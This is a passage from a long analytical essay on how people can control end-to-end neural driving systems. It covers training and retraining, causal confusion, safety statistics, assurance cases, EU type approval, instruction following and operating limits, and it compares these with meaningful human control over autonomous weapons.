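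The number c resembles the penalty for solid lines in a modular planner, but the planner uses its penalty every time it compares paths, while the reward is used only during training. A developer who changes c afterwards has to retrain the network to change how the vehicle drives. The same c applies to every solid line. If overtaking a slow tractor would save 60 seconds, a penalty of 20 points would not discourage it, even just before a blind bend, unless the developer had added a penalty for poor visibility.

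Most developers use rewards to refine a network that has already learned by imitation. According to *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, most of this later training still uses recorded situations, and the reward is often a rule-based score for the planned path. Such training scores a plan from where the human driver was and never puts the network where its own plan would have taken it.

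Developers also choose when to stop training. *MindDrive* (2025), a vision-language-action model, performed best after two rounds of reinforcement learning in simulation. Further rounds cut the share of test routes it completed successfully from 55.09 to 45.12 per cent. The paper suggests that the network had adapted too closely to its latest experience and lost some of its earlier understanding of scenes.

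### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

A network that copies drivers accurately can still drive badly, because good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Say the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and then drives badly for the rest of a trip of T steps. As long as εT is small, the expected number of bad steps is about

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … ≈ εT²/2.

At ten steps a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the formula gives an average of 18 bad steps per minute. If the network could recover within ten steps, the average would be 0.6.

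DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method for teaching a learned system to recover from its mistakes. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used it in *Testing Between the Test Cases* to train steering networks in a driving simulator. They first trained a network to copy an expert, then let it drive the whole route. Whenever it left its lane, they recorded the expert's steering command for that point and added it to the training data. They retrained the network on all the data and repeated the process until it stayed in lane. Their expert was a path-following program, but a person can do the same job.

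Expert correction is the most targeted way to influence a network through training, because the expert responds to situations that the network itself has created. When a car has followed a cyclist for ten seconds and the safety driver takes over and overtakes, the driver supplies a correction for exactly that case. But the correction becomes one example among thousands, and the driver will not know whether it had any effect until someone retrains the network and drives it again.

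Simulation lets developers create situations that they could not safely stage or wait for. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a simulator that generates camera and laser data. Its engineers have simulated a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. They can change the weather with a written prompt, place other road users, set the traffic lights, or replay a real drive with a different action, for example to test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead.

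The people who build a driving simulator decide how the other road users in it behave. If oncoming drivers always slow down for an overtaking car, a network trained in that simulator may learn to pull out into gaps that are too short on a real road.

### Causal confusion

A network can match its training recordings closely for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the standard account of this problem, describes a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the road and the dashboard, while the other's have the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes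 on only after braking has started.

To produce the effect experimentally, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input in five simple tasks, three of them Atari video games. They kept the demonstrations and the network design the same. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately on recordings it had not seen, but scored worse when it played.

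The same pattern appeared in other researchers' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

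The collision figures varied so much that they would prove little by themselves, but all three driving measures favour the network with less information.

More input made imitation worse because a driver's last action predicts the next one so well. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the recording has ten frames a second, a network that repeats the previous action is right in 29 of the 30 braking frames and wrong only in the first, when the braking begins. On the road, the previous action is the network's own rather than a human driver's, so a network that only repeats it will never start braking.

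In their 2019 remedy, de Haan and colleagues treated each of n input features as either causing the expert's action or merely accompanying it, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could run with any combination of features switched off, then compared combinations by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. In the two simplest tasks, a few tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. Asking the expert also worked in those tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other for similar results. They did not test the method on realistic driving. The method also cannot rely on recordings alone, because these do not in general show which of two things that occur together is the cause.

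Recent work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe planners that "drive by inertia", continuing the car's present motion instead of responding to the road. They attribute this to designs that mix the car's own speed and acceleration into the representation of the scene early on. Their own design makes one plan from the scene without these data and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines the two.

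*CausalVAD*, from some of the same researchers, directly tests how much a planner depends on its speed input. When Tang and colleagues set that input to zero in a standard planner, its average error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. They then trained a version that subtracts the influence of typical surroundings from its internal signals, and in the same test its error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. The test probably exaggerates the fault, because any good planner needs the car's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds. Even so, the improved planner depends heavily on this one input.

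Written reasoning has not solved the problem either. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models to consider how an accident might have been avoided before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. One model's accuracy rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent in scenes that called for stopping, but fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent in scenes that called for keeping speed. Oh and Lee then hid objects in the accident videos. People changed their decisions only when the object that caused the accident was hidden, while the models changed theirs about equally often whichever object was hidden. The training seems to have made the models more cautious without making them better at finding causes.

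In the cyclist scene, the car has been following at 13 km/h for 24 seconds. A network that relies on the car's recent motion would keep following whether the line was solid or dashed. Its developers might not fix this by collecting more recordings of overtaking, because in most frames of an overtaking manoeuvre the car also continues what it was doing a moment before.

### Repairing a fault

When a modular car misses cyclists at dusk, engineers can retrain P on more pictures taken at dusk and leave D and A alone. The car's behaviour may still change in unexpected ways, since D now receives different descriptions. But D will respond to any given description exactly as before, and the engineers can compare the old and new descriptions to see what changed.

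A fused network offers no such boundary. Let J(x) stand for how the output in scene x changes with each parameter, and e for the direction in which the output is wrong. One training step of size η on scene x changes the parameters by −ηJ(x)ᵀe. In another scene x′, the output then changes by approximately

f(x′; θ′) − f(x′; θ) ≈ −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ e.

This is zero only if the correction does not affect anything the network uses in x′. Developers would not want it to be zero everywhere, because the same effect lets a correction for one cyclist improve how the system handles the next one. But it can also spoil behaviour that was right before, which engineers call a regression.

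Researchers have measured regressions in driving models. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that ReCogDrive, a driving model built from a general vision-language model, overlooked kerbs and rocks after training on driving data, although the original model had recognised them. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures the effects of a deliberate repair. The researchers picked a dangerous scenario that their models handled badly, paired it with a similar harmless one, and tested the models on both before and after further training. The table shows the scores for one model, AutoVLA, out of a maximum of 1.

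| Stage | Dangerous scenario: safe passage | Harmless scenario: runs without incident | Harmless scenario: progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.595 | 0.982 | 0.948 |
| After training on fixed recordings | 0.227 | 0.914 | 0.978 |
| After two further rounds in which the model's own actions changed the scene | 0.785 | 0.963 | 0.915 |

The first attempt made the model much worse at the task it was meant to improve. Later rounds succeeded, but left the model slightly worse in the harmless scenario than it had been at the start. Another model in the study made more progress in the harmless scenario after its repair, so side effects can also be beneficial. Developers can tell whether side effects are harmful or beneficial only by testing scenarios they did not intend to change.

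Several methods limit how much a model forgets during further training. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds small trainable modules for difficult cases, which reduced forgetting by 41 per cent compared with retraining the whole model by reinforcement learning. An older method, which protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, also reduced forgetting but left more of the difficult cases unsolved than any other method in the comparison.

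*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the main network untouched. A separate module adds a small correction Δ to the network's action a_b, so the robot carries out a_b + Δ. The module learns from an operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong, and its training target is a_h − a_b, the difference between the operator's action and the network's. If the module receives a_b as an input, it can cancel a_b and output its own estimate of a_h, which makes it a small, poor imitator of the operator. Guo and colleagues treat this as another case of causal confusion and solve it by withholding a_b from the module. With two hours of human data, a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

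Engineers can restore the old behaviour exactly by removing such a module, but not by training a network in the opposite direction. They could also restore a saved copy of the old parameters, but would then lose every other improvement in the new release. It is uncertain how well the method would suit driving. An operator can correct a slow robot arm many times in an hour at little risk, but corrections for cars in fast traffic are harder to collect.

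### How many miles approval would need

Approval is a control point because the approver can refuse it. To decide well, the approver needs to know how often the car will fail, and a record of safe driving is weaker evidence of this than people might expect.

Let λ be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean record of this length would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore

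λ ≈ 3/n.

Human driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a car drives n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n, so its maker would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to some 474 million miles. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need more than four years to cover 300 million miles.

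Waymo reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. The 3/n rule gives just under 2 billion for the same motorway, but only if no fatal accident happens during testing.

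These figures also hold only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later and the car stays the same. A clean record on motorways is very little evidence of how safely the car will drive around cyclists. Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they happen more often. If one type of minor collision happened once in a million miles, 3 million clean miles would be enough, and the same fleet could drive them in 15 days.

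### What survives a retrained release

Retraining gives the car a new f, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again from zero. A maker that retrains its network every month could not collect 300 million miles on one release with a fleet of this size.

The old miles are still worth something if the maker can show that the new release is nearly as good as the old one. Every failure of the new release is either one that the old release would also have had or a regression. If r is the rate of regressions per mile, then

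λ_new ≤ λ_old + r.

The old release's record still puts an upper bound on λ_old, so the maker only has to bound r, the rate of fatal regressions. Showing that r is below one per 100 million miles again takes 300 million miles without a fatal regression, but these can be recorded miles. Engineers can run both releases on the same recordings and examine only the moments when their outputs differ in a way that matters. If that happened once every 10,000 miles, they would have 30,000 moments to examine.

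However, a recording only shows what happened after the old release acted. If the new release would have overtaken the cyclist, the engineers have to simulate everything that follows, and their estimate of r is only as accurate as the simulation. A release that drives differently may also get into situations that never occurred in the old recordings. Such comparisons therefore work best for small updates. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a new benchmark for repeated updates of learned planners, may make it easier to compare how developers handle such updates.

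### An assurance case for an end-to-end car

Because miles driven cannot show on their own that a system is safe enough, developers put together an assurance case, a structured argument for its safety with evidence for each step. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) developed parts of such a case for AV2.0, the end-to-end driving system of the British company Wayve, where one of the paper's seven authors works.

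The case starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, then replaces it with the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A supporting claim is that these requirements are complete and correct. The argument then has three parts, covering requirements, testing and the period after release, which are divided into 15 stages of work. For each stage, developers must show that the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are suitable, and that someone has checked each of these. This makes at least 150 smaller cases. Under the framework, developers also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk.

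Chen and colleagues illustrate three parts of the case. The evidence for requirements includes documents describing the permitted driving conditions, a score for the quality of the training and test data, change logs and audit reports. The evidence for testing consists of the résumés of test managers, engineers and developers, with reports confirming they are qualified. The third part lists methods for monitoring cars on the road, investigating incidents and managing changes.

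Much of this evidence remains valid after retraining because it does not depend on the network's parameters. A test manager's qualifications, for example, stay the same. For the same reason, the evidence provides little information about the network, and none of the three parts contains a driving result. A company could have excellent staff and complete records and still release a network that waits behind cyclists because of inertia. For results that depend on the parameters, the framework requires developers to assess the effects of each change, repeat the relevant tests and update the case.

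The supporting claim about requirements is probably the hardest to defend for a fused network. In the cyclist scene, someone would need to have specified whether the car may cross a double line, how long it should wait first and how large a gap it needs. The argument that the car meets all its requirements does not cover situations for which nobody wrote one.

A good assurance case names the people who approved each claim and the doubts they accepted. This makes it easier to establish who knew what, which helps satisfy the tracing condition of meaningful human control. The assurance case gives these people control over the car only if they are free to withhold the release when the evidence is poor.

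### Testing between the test cases

Engineers can derive one kind of evidence directly from a network's parameters, so they can produce it again for each release. Ordinary tests cover separate conditions, such as a clear day and thick fog, and a network might fail in conditions between them. Ghalan and colleagues looked for such failures in four small steering networks, two for a simulated highway and two for a city road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other was also trained in fog, at night and under a low sun.

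For each position on the road, they took a clear image and an image of the same view in, for example, fog. They then defined every blend of the two,

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A method called bound propagation passes this whole range of images through the network's layers and calculates limits that the steering output cannot exceed. These limits may be wider than the output's true range.

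To decide how much deviation was too much, they started from the 0.668 metres between the side of the car and the edge of its lane. At speed v, with wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

in T seconds. At 20 miles an hour, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the margin in 1.85 seconds, the time that Ghalan and colleagues had fitted to their highway tests. They compared this limit with the average steering deviation along the road.

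On the city road, the network trained in clear conditions seemed acceptable in full-strength fog, where its average deviation was 0.69 of the limit, but at 41 per cent strength the deviation reached 1.01 of the limit. Under a low sun, it was 0.37 of the limit at full strength and 1.87 at 60 per cent. The network left its lane in every simulated drive in both fog and low sun. An engineer who calculated the deviation only at full strength, without driving the route, would have approved the network.

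The calculation can also be too strict. The network trained in all four conditions drove the city road successfully in fog and at night, but failed the calculation for both. It failed because the method allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change at each of 133 positions in the most harmful way possible, which never happens in the simulator.

Each calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so developers could repeat it after every retraining, as could an outside assessor if the maker handed over the parameters. The method is still far from covering a real car. The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 simple units, controlled only the steering and drove at a constant speed in a simulator. Blending two pictures also only approximates thin fog. The method can only check requirements that someone has put into mathematical form, which is much easier for staying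 in a lane than for deciding whether to overtake a cyclist.

### Type approval in the European Union

In the EU, manufacturers need an authority's approval for a type of vehicle before they can sell it. Traditionally, much of this has meant testing components such as brakes and lights. Regulation 2022/1426 is the first European type-approval framework for automated driving systems. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses it as a response to the fact that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how these systems will behave on the road.

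Eriksson identifies three changes. The regulation limits automated driving to an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Testers judge how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios instead of how specific components work. Much of the scrutiny moves to public roads and to the period after sale, so testing and ordinary use are no longer clearly separate.

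Testing whole behaviour suits a fused network because testers do not need to find a perception or decision module. They can put a cyclist in front of the car and watch what it does. As with any external test, the car may pass for reasons that will not hold in the next scene. The maker also learns less from a failed test than from a faulty component. The maker finds out that the car pulled out too early, and then has to retrain the network and check for regressions.

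Eriksson's main criticism is that approval never resolves the uncertainty. Eriksson argues that the authorities let the cars onto the market and then keep adjusting the rules and the technology, which makes the public part of an experiment on the road. Some of this seems unavoidable, because by the 3/n calculation no practical test before sale could establish a fatality rate. That doesn't mean people on the road have agreed to take part, and a cyclist in front of the car cannot opt out.

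If much of a system's learning happens after sale, the regulator's power to act later matters more as a control point than the first approval. Regulators then need prompt, honest data from the maker and the legal power to restrict or withdraw a release. They also need to decide which updates require a new approval. Makers might put off safety improvements to avoid the delay if every retraining required one, but without any new approvals, the network on the road could soon differ greatly from the one that was approved.

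## Control through instructions and operating limits

Once a network is deployed, its parameters usually stay fixed until the next release. People can still choose the goal g in u = f(x, g) and decide where, when and how fast the machine runs. An instruction works only as far as the network has learned to follow it. A limit such as a maximum speed can hold regardless of what the network computes, if something other than the network enforces it.

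### Teaching a network to follow commands

The goal can be a route command such as "turn left at the next junction", a target speed or a sentence. The system learns what the goal means during training, when developers pair each recording with the instruction the driver was following.

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that drives a car from camera images and follows commands about which way to go at junctions. A person drove around a simulated town and pressed a button before each junction to indicate left, right or straight on. A fourth command, "continue", applied everywhere else. The network learned to reproduce the driver's action from the image and the command together.

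The researchers compared two ways of connecting the command to the network. In the simpler design, the command is one more input, and the network "is not forced to take the commands into account". In the other, the command selects one of several output branches, each of which learns only from recordings with its own command.

| Goal given to the network | Trips completed in the training town | Trips completed in a new town |
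|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| An arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% |

The arrow hardly helped, although it was always accurate. Cars that received it eventually left the road to take a short cut. On a one-fifth-scale physical truck, the network that took the command as an input missed 11.1 per cent of turns, while the network with the switch missed none.

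A switch ensures that the command affects the output, but each branch still contains only what the network learned from the drivers. The simulated town's driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so no command could make the network obey them. The set of commands is also fixed. A passenger behind the cyclist cannot ask this car to overtake, because "continue" covers both waiting and overtaking. Developers could add an overtaking command, but they would need recordings of drivers overtaking when given that command.

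### Why obedience has to be measured

Training gives a network a reason to use the command only where drivers in similar scenes did different things. Suppose that a share p of drivers turn right at a junction, steering by +a, and the rest turn left, steering by −a. A network that ignores the command does best by steering at the average, and its mean squared error is

4p(1 − p)a².

Suppose drivers at a junction steer by an angle a to the left or right, and a network trained on their driving ignores the turn command. Its lowest possible mean squared error there is a² if half the drivers turn right, but about 0.04a² if only one in a hundred does. Training therefore penalises ignoring the command about 25 times less in the second case, and the network might follow "turn right" almost everywhere else but still turn left at this junction. Codevilla and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples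 of each command, which corrects an overall shortage of right turns but not a shortage at one place.

Target speeds have the same weakness. If every recorded driver kept close to the posted limit, the target speed would add little to the information the network already had from road signs. The car might then fail to respond when a passenger asked for a slower ride.

Developers can measure how reliably a system follows commands by keeping the image fixed, changing the command and counting how often the action changes as it should. They need many trials, because a small number leaves a wide margin of error. The researchers drove the truck's 14-junction route three times, for a total of 42 turns. Even with no misses in 42 turns, the 3/n rule used earlier for miles without a failure gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 7 per cent on the miss rate.

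A car should not always obey, since a passenger may ask it to turn into a closed street. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) therefore separates the command the driver gives from the command the car should execute. Anyone who counts refusals also has to decide which were justified.

### Giving a model reasons

With language, people can state reasons as well as destinations. In CARE-Drive, Suryana and colleagues tested whether stating reasons changes what vision-language models decide in the cyclist scene. They used GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each model received a still image of the view through the windscreen and a text with facts such as speeds and distances, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

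The baseline instruction identified the model only as the car's decision-maker. The other version added 13 kinds of reason that experts had mentioned in interviews, including safety, compliance with rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness, but it did not include the experts' answer. The model always had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against each other.

The first stage looked for a model and a prompt that gave stable answers in line with the experts. The oncoming lane was empty and the car had been following for 24 seconds. Without the reasons, every model stayed behind in all 30 runs, whichever style of reasoning the prompt asked for. With the reasons, the models overtook this many times out of 30:

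| Reasoning that the prompt asked for | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 in two more scenes, using the prompt that compares both options. With no limit on explanation length, the model overtook in 77 per cent of runs on the empty road, 93 per cent with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, and 40 per cent with a car behind. Suryana and colleagues count the 93 per cent as agreement with the experts. But the experts had recommended overtaking when the adjacent lane was empty, and an approaching car is a reason not to overtake, so the higher figure looks more like a cause for concern than a success.

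The second stage kept this model and prompt, and the image always showed the oncoming car. The researchers changed the facts in the text and the permitted length of the explanation. The 120 combinations, with 30 runs each, gave 3,600 decisions. They summarised these with a logistic regression,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015C + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L,

where p is the probability of overtaking. C is the time to collision with the oncoming car and F the time spent following, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B, U and L equal 1 if there is a car behind, if the passenger is in a hurry, and if the explanation must be short. The table changes one factor at a time.

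| Situation | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, 12 seconds of following, nothing else | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The size of the gap affected the decision as it would for a careful driver, but the passenger's hurry affected it in the wrong direction. Following time had no detectable effect, although a long wait is the main reason to overtake. A car behind made overtaking more likely here but less likely on the empty road, so its effect depends on the scene.

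The length of the explanation has the largest coefficient, even though length is not a reason for or against overtaking. The model was influenced somewhat by relevant reasons and heavily by length.

### What a behavioural test can establish

Tracking is a matter of behaviour, so researchers can test it even in a model whose maker reveals nothing about its internal state.

The added text clearly changed the decision, raising the number of overtakes from 0 to 30, but it is uncertain which part of the text did so, or whether the model weighed anything. The researchers did not try an equally long text without reasons, or a single sentence that permits breaking a traffic rule when it is safe. In the abstract, they present CARE-Drive as a test of whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion they claim only systematic associations. They also chose the prompt because it agreed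 with the experts, so the selection partly explains that agreement.

The results are even less informative about a network that drives in real time. The model received the time to collision as text, with the same picture whether the gap was 8.5 seconds or 1.7, whereas a driving network has to judge the gap from its cameras. Answers with unlimited explanations took 17 to 20 seconds on average, much longer than an 8.5-second gap. Short explanations cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds, but the model then almost never overtook when a car was coming, so most of its sensitivity to reasons appeared with the unlimited explanations, which were too slow for driving.

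Suryana and colleagues connected the model to a simulated car, with short explanations. The car kept to the cyclist's speed while it waited for each answer, then overtook if the lane was empty and stayed behind otherwise. This can work for a decision that can wait, but it would not work for a network that has to produce a new path ten times a second. A network with no text input also could not receive the 13 reasons.

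### Scoring paths against people's reasons

Reasons can also stay outside the network. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, wrote them as formulas that score possible paths. With one reason for each person, the score of a path T is

S(T) = B(w) · Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(T, E),

where E describes how the other road users move, Fᵢ measures from 0 to 1 how well the path serves person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. B is a factor meant to discourage designers from neglecting anyone.

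In their version of the cyclist scene, a policymaker wants the car to respect the lane markings, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and dislikes having a car close behind. The car could follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and following scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the largest gap, while giving the policymaker more weight favoured following. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

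Weights are instructions that anyone can read and change, and the choice is calculated from them, so it does not depend on the system having learned to obey. The constants in the formulas matter just as much. At a given moment, a car 3 metres beyond the point where the lane penalty begins still scores e^(−0.6), or 0.55, for compliance. A driver who has waited 5 seconds longer than the formula allows scores e^(−1), or 0.37. The law forbids crossing a double line outright, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer may see it that way.

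The factor B protects people less than it seems to. It equals 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when someone's weight is zero. Because it depends only on the weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path the car chooses unless it is zero. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 1 per cent, the car would still choose whatever path suited the other two.

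The method needs several candidate paths, with the car's position and speed at each moment, and the positions of other road users over the same period. The 2025 paper says the method suits end-to-end planners, but the CARE-Drive paper says end-to-end models don't expose what such methods need. Each is partly right, because a network that outputs several paths supplies the candidates, but the other road users' positions must come from a separate perception system or from decoded outputs like UniAD's boxes. If a network outputs only one path, people can score it but have no alternative to choose. If it outputs only steering commands, they have no path to score.

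### Limits that hold whatever the network computes

An operational design domain becomes a control only when something enforces it. A dispatcher can refuse trips after dark. A program can compare the car's position with a permitted area on a map, called a geofence, and a timer can end the service after an hour. A speed cap replaces the network's requested speed with

v = min(v_network, v_max),

which holds for every possible set of parameters, so retraining cannot undo it.

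Such a cap can prevent harm even if nobody knows how the network works. A car that starts to brake after half a second, and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 21 metres from 50 km/h. If the cyclist falls 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h, although the cap does not make the network brake.

A geofence is less dependable if only the route enforces it. A navigation program can choose roads inside the permitted area, but the car may still leave that area if the network misses a turn. Engineers can add a stop that does not depend on the network, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and pulling over safely requires the network to drive.

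For this reason, limits work best when people apply them before the trip, though none of these limits could get the car past the cyclist. Deciding not to start is the most reliable limit because a parked car cannot misjudge a gap, but it also prevents the whole trip.

### Limits the machine must recognise

A map can contain a city boundary, but it cannot contain a sudden downpour. Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 2 per cent of a car's miles and makes failures 20 times as likely. If λ is the failure rate in other weather, the average is

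0.98λ + 0.02 × 20λ = 1.38λ.

A car that never drove in heavy rain would bring the average down to λ. If it failed to recognise a quarter of the rainy miles, the average would be about 1.10λ. That still seems a good result, but the misses are unlikely to be random. Conditions that stop a camera from seeing may also stop the system from detecting the problem, so the missed quarter may include the most dangerous miles.

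The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the degraded-performance warning, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers can compensate for a blinded camera only if they notice the problem or are warned in time.

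A company can instead impose a weather limit from outside. Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service during heavy rain on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause at about 11 a.m., according to the incident registry The Machine Record (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Even so, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo could suspend service across a whole region for some hours, but until it did, each car had to recognise flooded streets by itself.

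Road closures are similar. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) covers a June 2026 recall of thousands of cars, after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Road authorities could turn a closure into an external limit by sending it to the company to mark on the map. A police officer's hand signal, however, reaches the car only as part of the camera image x, not as a labelled input like a route command, so the officer's control depends on learned obedience.

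### Control that ends at launch

Operators of some weapons cannot intervene after launch, so they can choose only the area, the time and the type of target. Such weapons seem to violate the demand for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which Amoroso and Tamburrini credit to the British organisation Article 36 in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

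In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) calls this demand a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that act too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and arguably ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads. Wood argues that people control a weapon if they understand it well enough to foresee its effects and set its limits accordingly. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. An anti-tank weapon may be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when farmers are not driving heavy machinery. The commander could also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike.

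Wood also rejects part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. A thermostat is under its owner's control although it cannot respond to a moral reason, such as a visitor's illness. An owner who forgets the visitor still has control but has used it badly. By the same argument, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun even though they are using it criminally. Control is therefore much easier to have on Wood's view than under the tracking condition, and most of the moral question becomes whether people exercise it responsibly.

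In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that such weapons are tools in this sense, because people defer to computers, cannot follow how a neural network reaches its output, and have too little time to intervene. These objections mainly concern operators who supervise a weapon or approve its suggestions. Wood shares some of the worry, and thinks that software that recommends targets can lead people to hand over their judgment even if a human makes every final decision. But removing the human from the last step does not answer Schwarz's objection about opacity, because Schwarz thinks it is not enough to know what outcome someone has specified for the system.

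Opacity affects some limits more than others. A fuel tank or a timer can enforce limits on area and time whatever the network computes, but a limit on target type depends on the network recognising the target. Schwarz repeats a well-known story about a network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. The story may not be true as told, but it shows where Wood's argument is weakest. A commander who knows that a weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers can plan around that fault, but not around one that nobody has discovered.

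Limits on area and time still help with undiscovered faults, because a commander who chooses a nearly empty area depends much less on the network being right. If the expected number of civilian vehicles within reach is n, and the weapon mistakes each for a target with probability q, the expected number of wrongful strikes is at most nq. Suppose q is 2 per cent in tests but 50 per cent in the lighting conditions where the weapon is used. On a busy road with 20 vehicles, the upper limit rises from 0.4 to 10. On a road at night where n is 0.1, it rises from 0.002 to 0.05.

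A short mission also leaves less time for the situation to change, for example if soldiers surrender or civilians arrive. If such changes happen once every ten hours on average, the chance that none occurs is about 98 per cent over ten minutes and 61 per cent over five hours. Wood accepts that more distance in space and time calls for more precautions, but does not say at what point precautions would no longer be enough. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* notes that experts have not agreed on a threshold.

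Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could not know what they were launching. Retraining between missions raises a milder version of this problem. Schwarz points out that frequent software updates can keep operators from forming a reliable picture of how a system behaves. For example, if an update stops a fused network from confusing tanks with bulldozers but makes it confuse them with buses, a commander who follows the old precautions will keep it away from places with bulldozers but not from places with buses.

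## Reading and changing the network's internal states

Instructions and operating limits act on a fused network from outside. Researchers are also trying to recover an interface inside it, where a person could read what the network has perceived and correct it before the network outputs an action. Anyone with the parameters can print out the internal state, but it is much harder to find out what the numbers mean and whether the action depends on them.

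### What a recovered interface must do

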